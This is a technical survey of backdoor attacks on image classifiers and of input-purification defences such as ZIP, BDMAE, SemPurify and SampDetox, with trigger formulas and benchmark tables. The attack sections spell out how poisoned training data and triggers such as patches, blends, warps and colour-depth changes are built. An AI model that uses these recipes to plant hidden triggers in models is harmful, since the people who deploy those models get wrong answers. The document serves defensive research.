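# Removing backdoor triggers from third-party machine learning models through staged purification

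## Backdoored models from outside suppliers and what purification means

A backdoor, or trojan, is a hidden behaviour in a machine learning model that appears only when an input contains a particular pattern or change, called the trigger. On all other inputs, the model behaves normally. For example, a classifier with a backdoor might read traffic signs correctly but mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign when it has a yellow square stuck on it. Purification is the usual name for defences applied after training that either clean the inputs or repair the model. Staged purification cleans the inputs in several steps, each suited to one kind of trigger. Most of this work concerns image classifiers, which assign each image to one of a fixed set of classes.

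### How a backdoor enters a model

Training a large network takes a great deal of computing time, so many users pay someone else to train it, download a finished one, or send their inputs to a model on a provider's servers. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) worked out what an attacker can do in the first two cases. When training is outsourced, the user sends the trainer an architecture and a dataset, receives the weights (the numbers that training sets), and accepts the model if its accuracy on a private validation set reaches an agreed level. Because the user has fixed the architecture, the trainer cannot add a second network to detect the trigger and has to encode the detector in the weights. Gu and colleagues did this by poisoning the training set. They added copies of some training images with the trigger stamped on, gave the copies the labels they wanted, and trained more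 or less as usual.

Their results show why the buyer's check fails. A validation set holds only clean images, so nothing in it sets off the backdoor. On clean images of handwritten digits, the backdoored networks' error was never more than 0.17 percentage points above that of an honest network. On triggered images, the backdoored networks failed to give the attacker's chosen label at most 0.09% of the time. In a test on US traffic signs, a backdoored network classified more than 90% of stop signs with a sticker as speed-limit signs. The team also put a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

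Retraining does not reliably remove the problem either. In a second experiment, Gu and colleagues simulated a user who downloads the US sign model and adapts it to Swedish signs by retraining the last three layers from scratch on clean pictures. The adapted model scored 74.9% on clean signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger, while a model without the backdoor that went through the same steps scored 72.7% and 70.2%. Multiplying the input weights of the trigger-sensitive neurons by 20 before release lowered accuracy to 45.1% on triggered signs and 68.3% on clean ones. The backdoor survived retraining in a weaker form, in which the trigger caused a general loss of accuracy rather than a label of the attacker's choosing.

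An honest supplier can sell a backdoored model without knowing it, for example by training on outside data that someone has poisoned. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) considers an insider who can add a few pictures to a training set but knows nothing about the model or the rest of the data. Adding about 50 poisoned images to a face-recognition set of around 600,000 produced an attack that worked more than 90% of the time.

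Attackers can also plant a backdoor without altering the training data. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes attackers who edit a checkpoint (the saved file of weights) after training, publish a compromised image encoder that passes its backdoor on to every model built on it, or flip single bits in the memory of the machine that runs the model. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) adds malicious training code to the list. Inspecting the training data may not reveal these attacks, even if the supplier allows it.

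### The definition

Write $x$ for a clean image, $y$ for its true label, $\Delta$ for the trigger and $r$ for the function that puts the trigger into the image. A backdoored classifier $f$ then meets two conditions, here in the form that Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *BDFirewall*, give them:

$$f(x) = y, \qquad f(r(x, \Delta)) = y_t,$$

where $y_t$ is the label the attacker wants. The first condition gets the model past the buyer's tests, and the second is the attack. An attacker who controls training can pursue both by adding two losses together. *Hammer and Anvil* (2025), a study of backdoors in models that many parties train jointly, puts the attacker's aim this way: minimise the ordinary classification error on clean pairs plus the same error on triggered images with the attacker's labels. The digit experiments suggest that an ordinary network has ample room for the two tasks.

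The target label can be fixed or depend on the image's true label. *WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) replaces $y_t$ with a function $c(y)$ of the true label, which covers the two standard test cases. In an all-to-one attack, the model assigns every triggered image to the same class. In an all-to-all attack, it assigns each triggered image to the class after its true one, so a triggered 3 becomes a 4. Dirty-label attacks falsify labels in the training data. Clean-label attacks add the trigger only to images that already belong to the target class and leave the labels unchanged, so a person comparing labels with images finds no errors.

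### Two meanings of purification

A defender can intervene in what goes into $f$ or in $f$ itself, and researchers call both of these purification.

Input purification cleans each input before it reaches the model. The defender builds a cleaning function $g$ and hopes that $f(g(r(x,\Delta))) = y$. The weights of $f$ don't change, so the backdoor remains, and a triggered image that bypasses the purifier still gets the attacker's label. *BadToken* (2025) tested one such defence on an image-captioning model and notes that it weakened the attack without fully eliminating the backdoor. The purifier therefore has to run on every input for as long as the model is in use. Any damage it does also affects clean inputs, since the defender does not know which inputs carry a trigger.

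Model repair changes the weights to remove or weaken the backdoor itself. *PBP* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2024) uses "purification" in this sense for malware classifiers. The method first looks for neurons whose activity a backdoor has probably distorted. It then retrains the model briefly on clean data while reversing the direction of the updates for those neurons. Using 1% of the training data, it cut the attack's success rate from 100% to almost zero. If a repair like this works, inputs containing the trigger become harmless and need no further treatment.

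Which of the two a user can attempt depends mostly on their access to the model. Abad and colleagues describe a scale of access. A defender with white-box access sees the architecture, weights, training procedure and data, but doesn't know whether the data are poisoned. A defender with black-box access can only send inputs and read outputs. Anything in between is grey-box access, such as a downloaded model with open weights but unpublished training data.

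Repairing a backdoored model requires access to its weights and, nearly always, some clean data. *BackdoorBox* (Li, Ya and colleagues, 2023), a software toolbox of attacks and defences, lists white-box access and local clean samples as requirements for all four of its repair methods. Its two methods that pre-process the input work with black-box access. One also needs samples to train an auto-encoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds images. The other, ShrinkPad, shrinks the image and pads its border. It requires no weights, clean data or test queries, only the ability to alter the image before it reaches the model.

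Purifiers that train their own networks fall between these. In BDFirewall, Li and colleagues consider a customer who pays a cloud service for each prediction. Their rule is stricter than black-box access because the defender may not query the model at all while cleaning. They assume the defender has a small set of clean images that resembles the task's data. These images are called surrogate data because they stand in for the supplier's training set, which the customer never sees. Other input purifiers send test queries and use the answers to find the trigger, which costs money but gives some evidence about whether the cleaning has worked.

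Defenders usually assume a powerful attacker. Li and colleagues, for example, allow the attacker full control over data, training and weights. According to Abad and colleagues, defenders almost never test the separate assumption that the attacker also knows the defence.

### The standard attacks and the three classes of trigger

Papers on purification repeatedly consider the same few image attacks. These attacks differ in the function $r$, which determines what a purifier has to undo.

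BadNets, the attack from the paper of that name, replaces pixels. Let $m$ be a mask with the value 1 where the trigger goes and 0 elsewhere, and let $\odot$ mean multiplication pixel by pixel. Then

$$r(x, \Delta) = x \odot (1 - m) + \Delta \odot m.$$

The trigger replaces everything inside the mask and leaves the rest of the image unchanged. It may be a single bright pixel in the corner of a digit image, a small grid, a logo or a sticker. A purifier must find the masked region and then generate plausible content to fill it.

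Blended, from Chen and colleagues, takes a weighted sum over the whole picture:

$$r(x, \Delta) = (1 - \alpha)\, x + \alpha\, \Delta.$$

The pattern $\Delta$ can be any image, and the best-known choice is a picture of Hello Kitty. With $\alpha = 0.2$, each pixel is 80% original image and 20% pattern. The attacker can use a small $\alpha$ in the training set, where someone might inspect the images, and a larger one during the attack, because a stronger pattern works more often. The trigger covers the whole image but does not completely replace any part of it.

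SIG adds a faint wave. Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019), in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*, take an image $m$ columns wide and add to every pixel in column $j$ the value

$$v(j) = A \sin(2\pi j f / m),$$

which draws soft vertical stripes across the picture. In their traffic-sign tests the strength $A$ was 20 and the frequency $f$ was 6. SIG is a clean-label attack, and that has a price. The network already has good reasons to call a speed-limit sign a speed-limit sign, so it has little need to learn the stripes, and the attacker must mark many more pictures. In the digit experiments success fell off quickly once fewer than a fifth of the target class carried the signal.

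WaNet warps the image slightly instead of adding content to it. Nguyen and Tran write $r(x) = W(x, M)$, where the warping field $M$ gives, for each point in the new image, the point in the original from which to take its colour. To make $M$, they draw random displacements on a coarse four-by-four grid, scale them to a small fixed strength, interpolate smoothly to the full image size, and clip the field to stay within the image border. The network is also trained on images with other, randomly perturbed warps that keep their true labels, so it learns to respond to one exact warp and ignore similar ones.

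BPP reduces the number of colours. Wang, Zhai and Ma (2022), in *BppAttack*, take each colour value $x$, stored with $m$ bits, and round it to the nearest value that $d$ bits can express:

$$T(x) = q \cdot \mathrm{round}(x / q), \qquad q = \frac{2^m - 1}{2^d - 1}.$$

Here $q$ is the gap between neighbouring values that remain. With the usual 8 bits and their default of $d = 5$, the gap is about 8.2, so a value of 100 becomes about 99, and no value moves by more than about 4 on the scale from 0 to 255. Dithering then passes each pixel's rounding error on to its neighbours, which hides the colour bands that rounding can leave. The change is so small that it is hard to learn with ordinary training, and Wang and colleagues had to devise a special procedure. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, the attack succeeded 99.91% of the time, while accuracy on clean images was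 94.54%, against 94.88% for a model without a backdoor.

Li and colleagues sort such triggers into three classes by what they do to the area they touch. High-visibility triggers, such as BadNets, replace the pixels of a region. Semi-visibility triggers, such as Blended and SIG, lie faintly over the whole image. Low-visibility triggers, such as WaNet and BPP, change the image almost imperceptibly. Researchers disagree about how to measure visibility, and the classes do not rank triggers by how noticeable they are to people. Nguyen and Tran asked people to tell triggered traffic signs from clean ones, and Wang and colleagues repeated the test with their own attack included. The table gives the share of triggered images that participants judged to be clean.

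| Trigger | Class | Test by Nguyen and Tran | Test by Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | High-visibility | 8.7% | 4.2% |
| Blended | Semi-visibility | 1.4% | 2.3% |
| SIG | Semi-visibility | 2.7% | 1.7% |
| WaNet | Low-visibility | 38.6% | 42.0% |
| BPP | Low-visibility | not included | 50.7% |

People spotted the semi-visible patterns slightly more often than the patches, and did no better than chance with BPP. The classes are therefore more useful as a guide to removing triggers than to how visible they are. A defender can cut out a patch and repaint the region, subtract a semi-visible pattern from the whole picture, or disturb a delicate signal like BPP's.

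That last option, like Li and colleagues' third class, is based on the observation that a little noise usually breaks a low-visibility trigger. WaNet's training gives one plausible reason, since the network has learned to ignore every warp but the right one. A trigger that breaks under random noise on each pixel may still survive being photographed, though. When Nguyen and Tran photographed their triggered pictures off a screen under poor conditions, the attack still succeeded nearly every time.

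A semantic trigger is a feature of the scene itself, such as the green cars in *Hammer and Anvil*, and fits none of the three classes. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) describe a classifier that labels every car with a racing stripe as a bird. Any photograph of such a car activates the backdoor, so the attacker doesn't need to alter the digital image or be present. *Beyond Corner Patches* (2026) used an image-editing model to produce training pictures in which the trigger, such as black sunglasses on a person, has natural lighting and perspective.

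This kind of trigger is hard to remove by cleaning inputs, because a purifier separates what belongs in a picture from what does not, and the green paint belongs there. To disable the trigger, the defender would have to know that the car's color was the problem and change it in the image. None of the eleven attacks in BDFirewall's experiments uses a natural trigger like this, so a method that succeeds against all eleven may still fail on the green car.

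### Three numbers, and why one of them misleads

Three measures describe how well a defence works. Clean accuracy (CA) is the share of trigger-free inputs that the model classifies correctly with the defence in place. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs that get the attacker's label. Poisoned-sample accuracy (PA) is the share of triggered inputs that get their true label. A sensible test of ASR and PA uses only inputs whose true label differs from the attacker's, since otherwise a correct answer would count as a successful attack.

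ASR and PA do not add up to 100%, because a triggered image can also end up with a wrong label that nobody chose. One of BDFirewall's comparisons makes a good example. Li and colleagues ran ZIP, an earlier purifier that damages the whole image and then restores it, against the Blended attack on CIFAR-10. Scaled to 1,000 triggered pictures, their percentages come to these counts:

| | True label | Attacker's label | Some other label |
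|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 1 | 999 | 0 |
| After ZIP | 307 | 293 | 400 |

ASR falls from 99.9% to 29.3%, but PA rises only to 30.7%, so the model still gets more than two thirds of the triggered pictures wrong. For 400 of them, it gives neither the attacker's label nor the correct one. ASR alone counts these as stopped attacks, although the user still gets a wrong answer. If the task is reading road signs, misreading a stop sign as "no overtaking" is hardly safer than misreading it as a speed limit.

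In the same test, CA fell from 93.5% to 78.0%, so the cleaning itself lost about 155 correct answers per 1,000 clean pictures. That loss is large, but far too small to explain a PA of 30.7%. Most of the remaining errors must come from the trigger, either from what is left of the pattern or from what it had already done to the picture underneath.

A purifier can achieve a low ASR and still leave the classifier useless. For example, if it turns every picture into the same grey square, the model gives every picture the same label, and ASR is zero unless that label happens to be the attacker's. PA reveals this failure. Work on model repair often reports only CA and ASR, which makes its results harder to compare with those of input purifiers.

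### Diffusion models

Many input purifiers restore images with a diffusion model, a generative model that learns to remove noise step by step. Ho, Jain and Abbeel set out the standard version in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020). A fixed forward process adds a little random noise to an image at each of many steps, until almost only noise is left. A neural network then learns the reverse process, from noise back to an image.

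One forward step shrinks the image slightly and adds fresh Gaussian noise $z_t$, with a small number $\beta_t$ setting how much:

$$x_t = \sqrt{1-\beta_t}\; x_{t-1} + \sqrt{\beta_t}\; z_t.$$

Nobody has to carry out these steps one at a time. After two steps the original image $x_0$ has the factor $\sqrt{(1-\beta_1)(1-\beta_2)}$. The two doses of noise are independent, so their variances add, to $(1-\beta_2)\beta_1 + \beta_2$, which equals $1 - (1-\beta_1)(1-\beta_2)$. The pattern continues. If $a_t$ is the product of all the factors $(1-\beta_s)$ up to step $t$, then

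$$x_t = \sqrt{a_t}\; x_0 + \sqrt{1 - a_t}\; z,$$

where $z$ is a single draw of standard Gaussian noise. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, this shortcut lets training jump to any noise level directly instead of simulating all the earlier steps. At $a_t = 0.9$ the image keeps a weight of 0.95 and the noise has 0.32, and the picture looks grainy. At $a_t = 0.5$ both have a weight of 0.71, and fine detail is gone.

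In training, the network receives $x_t$ and the step number and learns to estimate the noise $z$. Anyone who knows the noise can solve the formula for the original image. Since the estimate is imperfect, the model usually goes back one step at a time, estimating the noise again at each step. *Diffusion Models* (2025) describes diffusion as two coupled processes, one that destroys structure and one that learns to recover it.

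The reverse process generates a new picture from pure noise, but a purifier starts from the suspicious picture. It adds noise up to a chosen step, or damages the picture in another way, such as blurring, and then uses the model to rebuild it. The network has learned what clean images look like, so it tends to restore the edges, textures and shapes that occur in them, but it has not learned to restore triggers.

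How well this works depends on the amount of damage. A little damage may break a trigger that warps the image or changes its colour depth, but leave a solid white square visible. The purifying model then treats the square as part of the scene and restores it. Enough damage to remove the square also removes much of the real content, and the model fills the gap with something plausible that may belong to another class. The number of steps also matters, because each reverse step is a full pass through a large network and adds to the user's wait.

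## ZIP and SemPurify, which treat every trigger alike

The simplest way to decide how much to damage each image is to give every image the same treatment. ZIP (Zero-shot Image Purification) works this way, and researchers regularly use it as the baseline for newer purifiers. Shi, Du and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Black-box Backdoor Defense via Zero-shot Image Purification*, designing it for a user who has no clean images, cannot see the model's weights and does not know what kind of trigger to expect.

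ZIP blurs the image and sometimes removes its colour to damage any trigger. A diffusion model that OpenAI had already trained on ordinary photographs then restores the lost detail. The restored image should keep a car or a face, which the model has learned to draw, but not a trigger such as a patch of random pixels.

### How ZIP restores a blurred image

Suppose the blur divides an image $x$ into blocks of $n \times n$ pixels and keeps only the average of each block. Call this operation $A$. Another operation, $A^{\dagger}$, brings the result back to full size by copying each average to every pixel in its block. Applying both gives a blocky version of the image, and the original is the sum of that blocky version and the detail that the averaging lost:

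$$x = A^{\dagger}A\,x + (I - A^{\dagger}A)\,x,$$

where $I$ leaves an image as it is. If a block has four pixels with the values 10, 20, 30 and 40, the coarse part is 25 in every pixel and the detail is −15, −5, 5 and 15. Conversion to greyscale fits the same scheme, with the three colour values of a single pixel as the block.

Shi and colleagues write a triggered image as $x + p$, where $p$ is the change that the trigger makes. The blurred copy is then $x^A = A(x+p)$, and the clean image that the defender wants is

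$$x = A^{\dagger}x^A - A^{\dagger}A\,p + (I - A^{\dagger}A)\,x.$$

The defender can compute $A^{\dagger}x^A$ but does not know $p$, and has thrown away the detail because it may contain part of the trigger. ZIP ignores the term with $p$ and uses the diffusion model to generate new detail.

The diffusion model starts from pure noise instead of a noisy version of the input, and ZIP uses the blurred copy to steer the result. Let $x_t$ be the noisy image at step $t$, $\hat z_t$ the network's estimate of the noise in it, and $a_t$ the same quantity as in the account of diffusion above, close to 0 when the image is almost all noise and close to 1 when it is almost clean. At each step, ZIP replaces the coarse part of $x_t$ with the coarse part of the input, at a matching level of noise:

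$$\hat x_t = \sqrt{a_t}\,A^{\dagger}x^A + \sqrt{1-a_t}\,A^{\dagger}A\,\hat z_t + (I - A^{\dagger}A)\,x_t.$$

The trouble is that the coarse part of the input still contains a blurred trigger, $A^{\dagger}A\,p$, and its weight $\sqrt{a_t}$ grows as the picture clears. Shi and colleagues show that if ZIP steers in this way to the end, the output is the clean image plus the blurred trigger, plus an error that affects only the fine detail. They therefore loosen the steering as the image becomes clearer:

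$$\tilde x_t = (1 - a_t^{\lambda})\,\hat x_t + a_t^{\lambda}\,x_t.$$

With $\lambda = 0$, the diffusion model ignores the input and generates a picture of its own. With a very large $\lambda$, the steering continues almost to the last step. At $a_t = 0.9$, for example, the steered image has a weight of 0.19 if $\lambda$ is 2, and 0.65 if $\lambda$ is 10. An ordinary denoising step follows:

$$x_{t-1} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\beta_t}}\left(\tilde x_t - \frac{\beta_t}{\sqrt{1-a_t}}\,\hat z_t\right) + \sigma_t z,$$

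where $z$ is fresh noise and $\sigma_t$ sets its size. When ZIP uses both blur and greyscale, it computes $\hat x_t$ for each and takes the average. In the experiments, a faster sampling method called DDIM cut the process to 20 steps.

### ZIP's own results

Shi and colleagues tested three attacks: BadNets, a Blended attack with a pattern of random noise, and PhysicalBA, a patch attack designed to survive changes in the patch's position and appearance. They compared ZIP with ShrinkPad and with the blur alone. These are the averages on CIFAR-10, in per cent:

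| Defence | CA | ASR | PA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.62 | 99.56 | 10.41 |
| ShrinkPad | 68.23 | 34.04 | 40.57 |
| Blur alone | 51.98 | 8.64 | 48.25 |
| ZIP | 77.23 | 5.87 | 72.47 |

Without a defence, PA is about 10% because a tenth of the test pictures already belong to the attacker's class. Blurring alone stops most attacks, but the classifier is then wrong about half the time. Restoring the image recovers 25 points of clean accuracy. ShrinkPad's results varied widely around its average. It did fairly well against BadNets and Blended, but PhysicalBA still succeeded 90.50% of the time.

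ZIP lowered CA from 96.65% to 95.79% on the German traffic-sign dataset GTSRB, and from 87.27% to 84.24% on Imagenette, a set of larger photographs in ten classes. With ZIP, ASR averaged 7.10% on GTSRB and 8.94% on Imagenette. ZIP's weakest result was against Blended on CIFAR-10, where ASR fell to 7.75% but PA was only 57.98%, so about a third of the triggered pictures got a wrong label other than the one the attacker chose.

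Two further comparisons on Imagenette suggest what each part of ZIP does. DiffPure adds noise to the image and then removes it, but doesn't blur the image. Against it, BadNets still succeeded 91.41% of the time and Blended 43.82%. DDNM restores images using the same split into coarse part and detail as ZIP, but it keeps the coarse part of the input throughout. Applied after a blur, it cut BadNets to 9.14% but left Blended at 93.37%, because it restored the pattern. ZIP got both below 9%. The blur seems to defeat BadNets' small patch, while loosening the steering seems to defeat Blended's pattern.

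Other teams have had less success with ZIP. *Lite-BD* (2026) found that BadNets still succeeded 100% of the time on CIFAR-10 despite ZIP. ZIP also left patch triggers recognisable in *BadToken*'s captioning experiment.

### Why one strength does not suit every trigger

Shi and colleagues varied the size of the blur on Imagenette to find out how strong it should be. The table lists CA, ASR and PA, in that order.

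| Size of blur | BadNets | Blended | PhysicalBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks of 2×2 pixels | 84.05 / 7.55 / 83.97 | 84.05 / 26.11 / 63.46 | 90.24 / 22.88 / 79.89 |
| Blocks of 4×4 pixels | 82.77 / 7.15 / 82.39 | 81.42 / 8.35 / 78.36 | 87.26 / 10.91 / 86.54 |
| Blocks of 8×8 pixels | 72.38 / 13.41 / 72.50 | 71.03 / 7.69 / 67.13 | 76.58 / 19.43 / 76.43 |

The lightest blur works best against BadNets, but a quarter of the Blended attacks still succeed. The heaviest blur lowers clean accuracy by about ten points compared with the middle setting, and it raises ASR for the two patch attacks. Greyscale alone left Blended's ASR at 99.40%, since the pattern is still there in shades of grey.

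ZIP's main Imagenette results match those for the 2×2 blur against BadNets and the 4×4 blur against the other two attacks. Shi and colleagues also set $\lambda$ to 2 against Blended and to 10 against the patches, which makes sense because a blended pattern survives in the coarse part of the image and the diffusion model needs more freedom to remove it. But a user who doesn't know the attack can't choose the settings to match it. Using 4×4 blocks throughout would have lowered PA for BadNets by only 1.6 points, so the blur size matters little for these three attacks. The effect of using a single $\lambda$ is unknown.

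The problem is much worse across a wider range of patches. The BDMAE paper, which proposes a rival defence, tested a mild and a strong blur with no diffusion model afterwards. On CIFAR-10, when the trigger was a single coloured pixel, the mild blur kept CA at 92.0% but left ASR at 99.4%. The strong blur cut ASR to 3.5% but also cut CA to 65.6%. On photographs of faces 224 pixels wide, the same strong blur did almost no harm to CA, which was 95.2%, but the triggers, icons 15 pixels wide, still worked 89.4% of the time.

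ShrinkPad's results were harder to predict, and they show that a stronger setting can reduce accuracy without improving protection. On CIFAR-10, widening the border from 4 to 8 pixels raised the average ASR for patches of different sizes from 45.0% to 57.9% and lowered CA by four points.

Li and colleagues attribute ZIP's failures to its uniform treatment of the whole image, regardless of the kind of trigger. Their BDFirewall uses a different treatment for each kind. Another approach is to damage only the part of the image where the trigger is.

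### BDMAE, which repairs only the suspicious region

BDMAE takes this local approach using a masked autoencoder, a network trained to fill in the hidden parts of a picture from the visible parts. BDMAE divides the image into a 14 by 14 grid of tiles, hides three quarters of them at random, and has the autoencoder fill them in. It repeats this with different tiles hidden and gives every tile two scores.

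One score measures how much the restored tile differs from the original. The autoencoder can usually reconstruct part of a dog from the rest of the dog, but it can't reconstruct a coloured square in the corner from the rest of the image. The other score depends on whether hiding a tile changes the suspect model's predicted label, which may mean that the tile contains the trigger. The first score works better for large, complex triggers, and the second for tiny ones. BDMAE then checks groups of neighbouring tiles, since most trigger patches are in one piece, and replaces only the tiles with high scores.

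This does little damage to clean images and is very effective against patches. On CIFAR-10, Shi and colleagues measured a CA of 81.44% and an ASR of 1.12% for BDMAE against BadNets, both better than ZIP's 78.97% and 5.53%. But against Blended, BDMAE's ASR was 99.88%, compared with 7.75% for ZIP. Blended's pattern covers the whole image, leaving no clean area to restore it from and no small group of tiles to replace. Hiding some tiles leaves the pattern visible in the others, so the model's prediction may not change.

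The BDMAE paper says the method is meant for local triggers, and suggests transforming the whole image first if the trigger might cover all of it. That would again require deciding how strong the transformation should be.

### How SemPurify uses the content of the image

*SemPurify* (Yu, Meerza and colleagues, October 2026) applies the same uniform damage as ZIP but repairs the picture differently. ZIP's diffusion model works only from the blurred picture and must infer what was in it. *SemPurify* records what the picture shows before blurring it, then uses that record to guide the repair.

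SemPurify first records what an image contains, using the Recognize Anything Model, a separate network that lists the objects and scenes in an image. This network's encoder turns the image into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that describe visual features. The rest of the network turns the embeddings into tags, such as "church", "tower" or "stormy". SemPurify saves the embeddings $S_e$ and the tags $S_t$, then applies a blur or a similar transformation to the image to get a damaged copy $x^+$.

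A text-to-image diffusion model of the Stable Diffusion type then rebuilds the picture. It works on a compressed version of the image, $u_t$, which it denoises step by step:

$$u_{t-1} = D(u_t, t, x^+, S_e, S_t) + \sigma_t z.$$

Here $D$ is the denoising network with all its guidance. The damaged copy provides the layout through ControlNet, an add-on that lets an image steer the generator. The tags serve as a text prompt, and the embeddings enter through extra layers that compare them with the image being generated. Yu and colleagues used a restoration network that other researchers had already trained to sharpen photographs, and did not train it further on any images from the tests. A user therefore needs no clean data from the task, but has to trust the tagging model.

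SemPurify extracts the embeddings and tags before it blurs the image, so they could retain information about the trigger. Yu and colleagues give an example of a church image with a BadNets patch that makes the classifier answer "dog". The patch added the tags "daylight" and "lead to", but none related to dogs. This is the expected result, because the tagging model has no backdoor linking the patch to dogs. One image is weak evidence, though, and tags contain far less information about the image than embeddings do.

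The table shows the results of their test of the two kinds of guidance on Imagenette, with PA first and then ASR. "Cartoon" is a Blended attack that uses a faint picture of a blue elephant instead of random noise.

| Attack | Embeddings only | Tags only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 83.36 / 1.07 | 69.22 / 0.16 | 83.18 / 0.99 |
| Blended noise | 81.98 / 0.31 | 70.77 / 0.02 | 82.64 / 0.28 |
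| Cartoon | 72.58 / 6.96 | 60.22 / 0.31 | 77.65 / 6.11 |
| WaNet | 82.70 / 1.80 | 65.37 / 0.39 | 76.91 / 1.55 |

With tags alone, ASR is lowest in every row, but PA is 11 to 17 points lower than with embeddings alone. A tag like "church" is not enough to rebuild a particular church. The embeddings restore much more of the image and perhaps a little of the trigger too, which would explain the slightly higher ASR.

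Yu and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of guidance complement each other. The evidence comes mostly from the cartoon trigger, where adding tags to the embeddings raises PA by five points. Adding tags raises PA by less than one point for Blended noise, doesn't raise it for BadNets, and lowers it for WaNet. The WaNet figure is doubtful, however, because their main results list a PA of 82.34% for the full method on the same dataset. Either way, most of the improvement comes from the embeddings.

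### How SemPurify compares with the others

In their main experiment, Yu and colleagues compared SemPurify with five other purifiers, giving none of them clean data or access to the model's weights. Two of the five have not been described yet. *DataElixir* (2023) tries to detect which images carry a trigger, then purifies only those with a diffusion model, and SampDetox adds weak noise to the whole image and stronger noise where it finds a highly visible trigger. The averages below are for CIFAR-10, over BadNets, PhysicalBA, Blended noise, a blended Hello Kitty and WaNet.

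| Defence | CA | ASR | PA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.36 | 99.89 | 10.08 |
| ShrinkPad | 65.30 | 21.86 | 43.48 |
| BDMAE | 88.27 | 40.32 | 45.92 |
| ZIP | 75.66 | 2.73 | 71.71 |
| DataElixir | 88.57 | 1.32 | 68.94 |
| SampDetox | 78.13 | 0.90 | 74.45 |
| SemPurify | 86.29 | 1.19 | 85.00 |

SemPurify lowers clean accuracy by about three points, compared with nearly fourteen for ZIP, and it correctly classifies far more of the triggered images than any other method. Its PA is almost as high as its CA, so a trigger makes little difference once SemPurify has cleaned the image. It also had the best average PA on the other two datasets, 85.76% on GTSRB and 82.57% on Imagenette, with ASRs of 2.35% and 3.18% respectively.

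BDMAE's average again obscures its dependence on local triggers. Its ASR was 0.66% for BadNets, but 57.27% for WaNet and 97.00% for Hello Kitty. Yu and colleagues also measured how closely each purified image resembled the original. BDMAE scored best in most cases, including 0.99 for WaNet on a scale where 1 means identical. However, a defence that finds nothing to repair leaves the trigger in place and still scores very well on this measure.

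DataElixir has a similar weakness for a different reason. It leaves images it does not flag unchanged, which protects CA but also lets through the triggers it misses. With DataElixir, ASR was 56.13% for WaNet on GTSRB and 96.66% for Blended noise on Imagenette. The comparison is somewhat unfair because DataElixir can also clean a training set before training, and Yu and colleagues used it only on test images.

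SemPurify does less well on traffic signs. CA on GTSRB fell from 98.08% to 90.81% on average, and to 81.64% for the model with the WaNet backdoor. For plain BadNets patches on the same signs, BDMAE had a PA of 97.72%, five points higher than SemPurify's. This may be partly because general tags help little here. "Traffic sign" describes speed limits of 30 and 80 equally well, and a generator that redraws a sign only 32 pixels wide can easily get a digit wrong. Shi and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation of ZIP, which may restore an image badly if the image is unlike anything in the diffusion model's training data.

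The method also works on a model that enlarges images rather than classifying them. Yu and colleagues tested it on a backdoored model that draws a black bug when the input contains the trigger. Without a defence, the output for triggered inputs had a similarity of 0.86 to the attacker's picture. SemPurify reduced that to 0.20, and ZIP to 0.38. For clean inputs, similarity to the correct output fell from 0.89 to 0.78 with SemPurify and to 0.69 with ZIP.

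Despite its large generator, SemPurify took only 0.51 seconds per Imagenette picture on an Nvidia A100 graphics processor, about half as long as ZIP, which took 1.04 seconds. BDMAE took 0.21 seconds, SampDetox 12.2 and DataElixir 15.3. But SemPurify needs much more memory, using 5.8 gigabytes to ZIP's 1.6 and BDMAE's 0.5. ZIP can process small pictures faster by combining 64 of them into one large image. When Shi and colleagues did this on a cheaper graphics card, the time per CIFAR-10 picture fell from 2.3 seconds to 0.07.

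### Whether the steps need to follow visibility

SemPurify's three steps are not ordered by trigger visibility. Every image goes through the same extraction, damage and restoration, with no attempt to identify the kind of trigger. Its results therefore test whether a purifier needs separate treatments for different kinds of trigger. On CIFAR-10, its PA was more than ten points higher than that of SampDetox, which adjusts its treatment to visibility, and its ASR was almost identical. At least for the triggers in this experiment, better restoration improved the results more than better-targeted damage did.

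Yu and colleagues did not test SemPurify against BDFirewall, the method that follows the order of visibility most strictly, because BDFirewall needs clean images to calibrate its detection thresholds, and they consider such images unavailable to a user with only black-box access. That is a consistent rule for their comparison, but it does not show which method works better for a user who has a few clean images. Comparing scores from the two papers doesn't show this either, because each team trained its own backdoored models and used a different set of attacks.

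The patches in SemPurify's tests were also very small, 2 by 2 pixels on the small pictures and 9 by 9 on the large ones, or at most 0.4% of the image. A modest blur is enough to break a patch of that size, so the tests leave out the hardest case for a uniform treatment, a large solid patch that only heavy damage would remove. SemPurify's guidance would not help with a semantic trigger such as the green car either, because it is designed to preserve what the scene contains.

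## SampDetox, which sets the noise by how visible the trigger is

*SampDetox* (Yang, Jia and colleagues, 2024) adds light noise to most of an image and heavy noise only to the suspicious parts, so that it can remove a large patch without ruining the rest of the picture. The premise is that a little noise breaks barely visible triggers, while triggers that withstand noise are visible enough to find.

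### The experiment behind the premise

To measure visibility, Yang and colleagues used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which Wang, Bovik and colleagues (2004), in *Image Quality Assessment*, designed to match human judgements better than pixel-by-pixel error does. It compares small windows at the same place in two images. For windows $u$ and $w$ with mean brightness $\mu$, standard deviation $\sigma$ and covariance $\sigma_{uw}$,

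$$\mathrm{SSIM}(u,w) = \frac{(2\mu_u\mu_w + C_1)(2\sigma_{uw} + C_2)}{(\mu_u^2+\mu_w^2+C_1)(\sigma_u^2+\sigma_w^2+C_2)},$$

where $C_1$ and $C_2$ are small constants that keep the ratio stable in dark or flat windows. Identical windows score 1, and the score for a whole image is the average over its windows. Wang, Bovik and colleagues altered a photograph of a boat in several ways that all had the same mean squared error. Shifting the brightness gave an SSIM of 0.99, and blurring gave 0.71.

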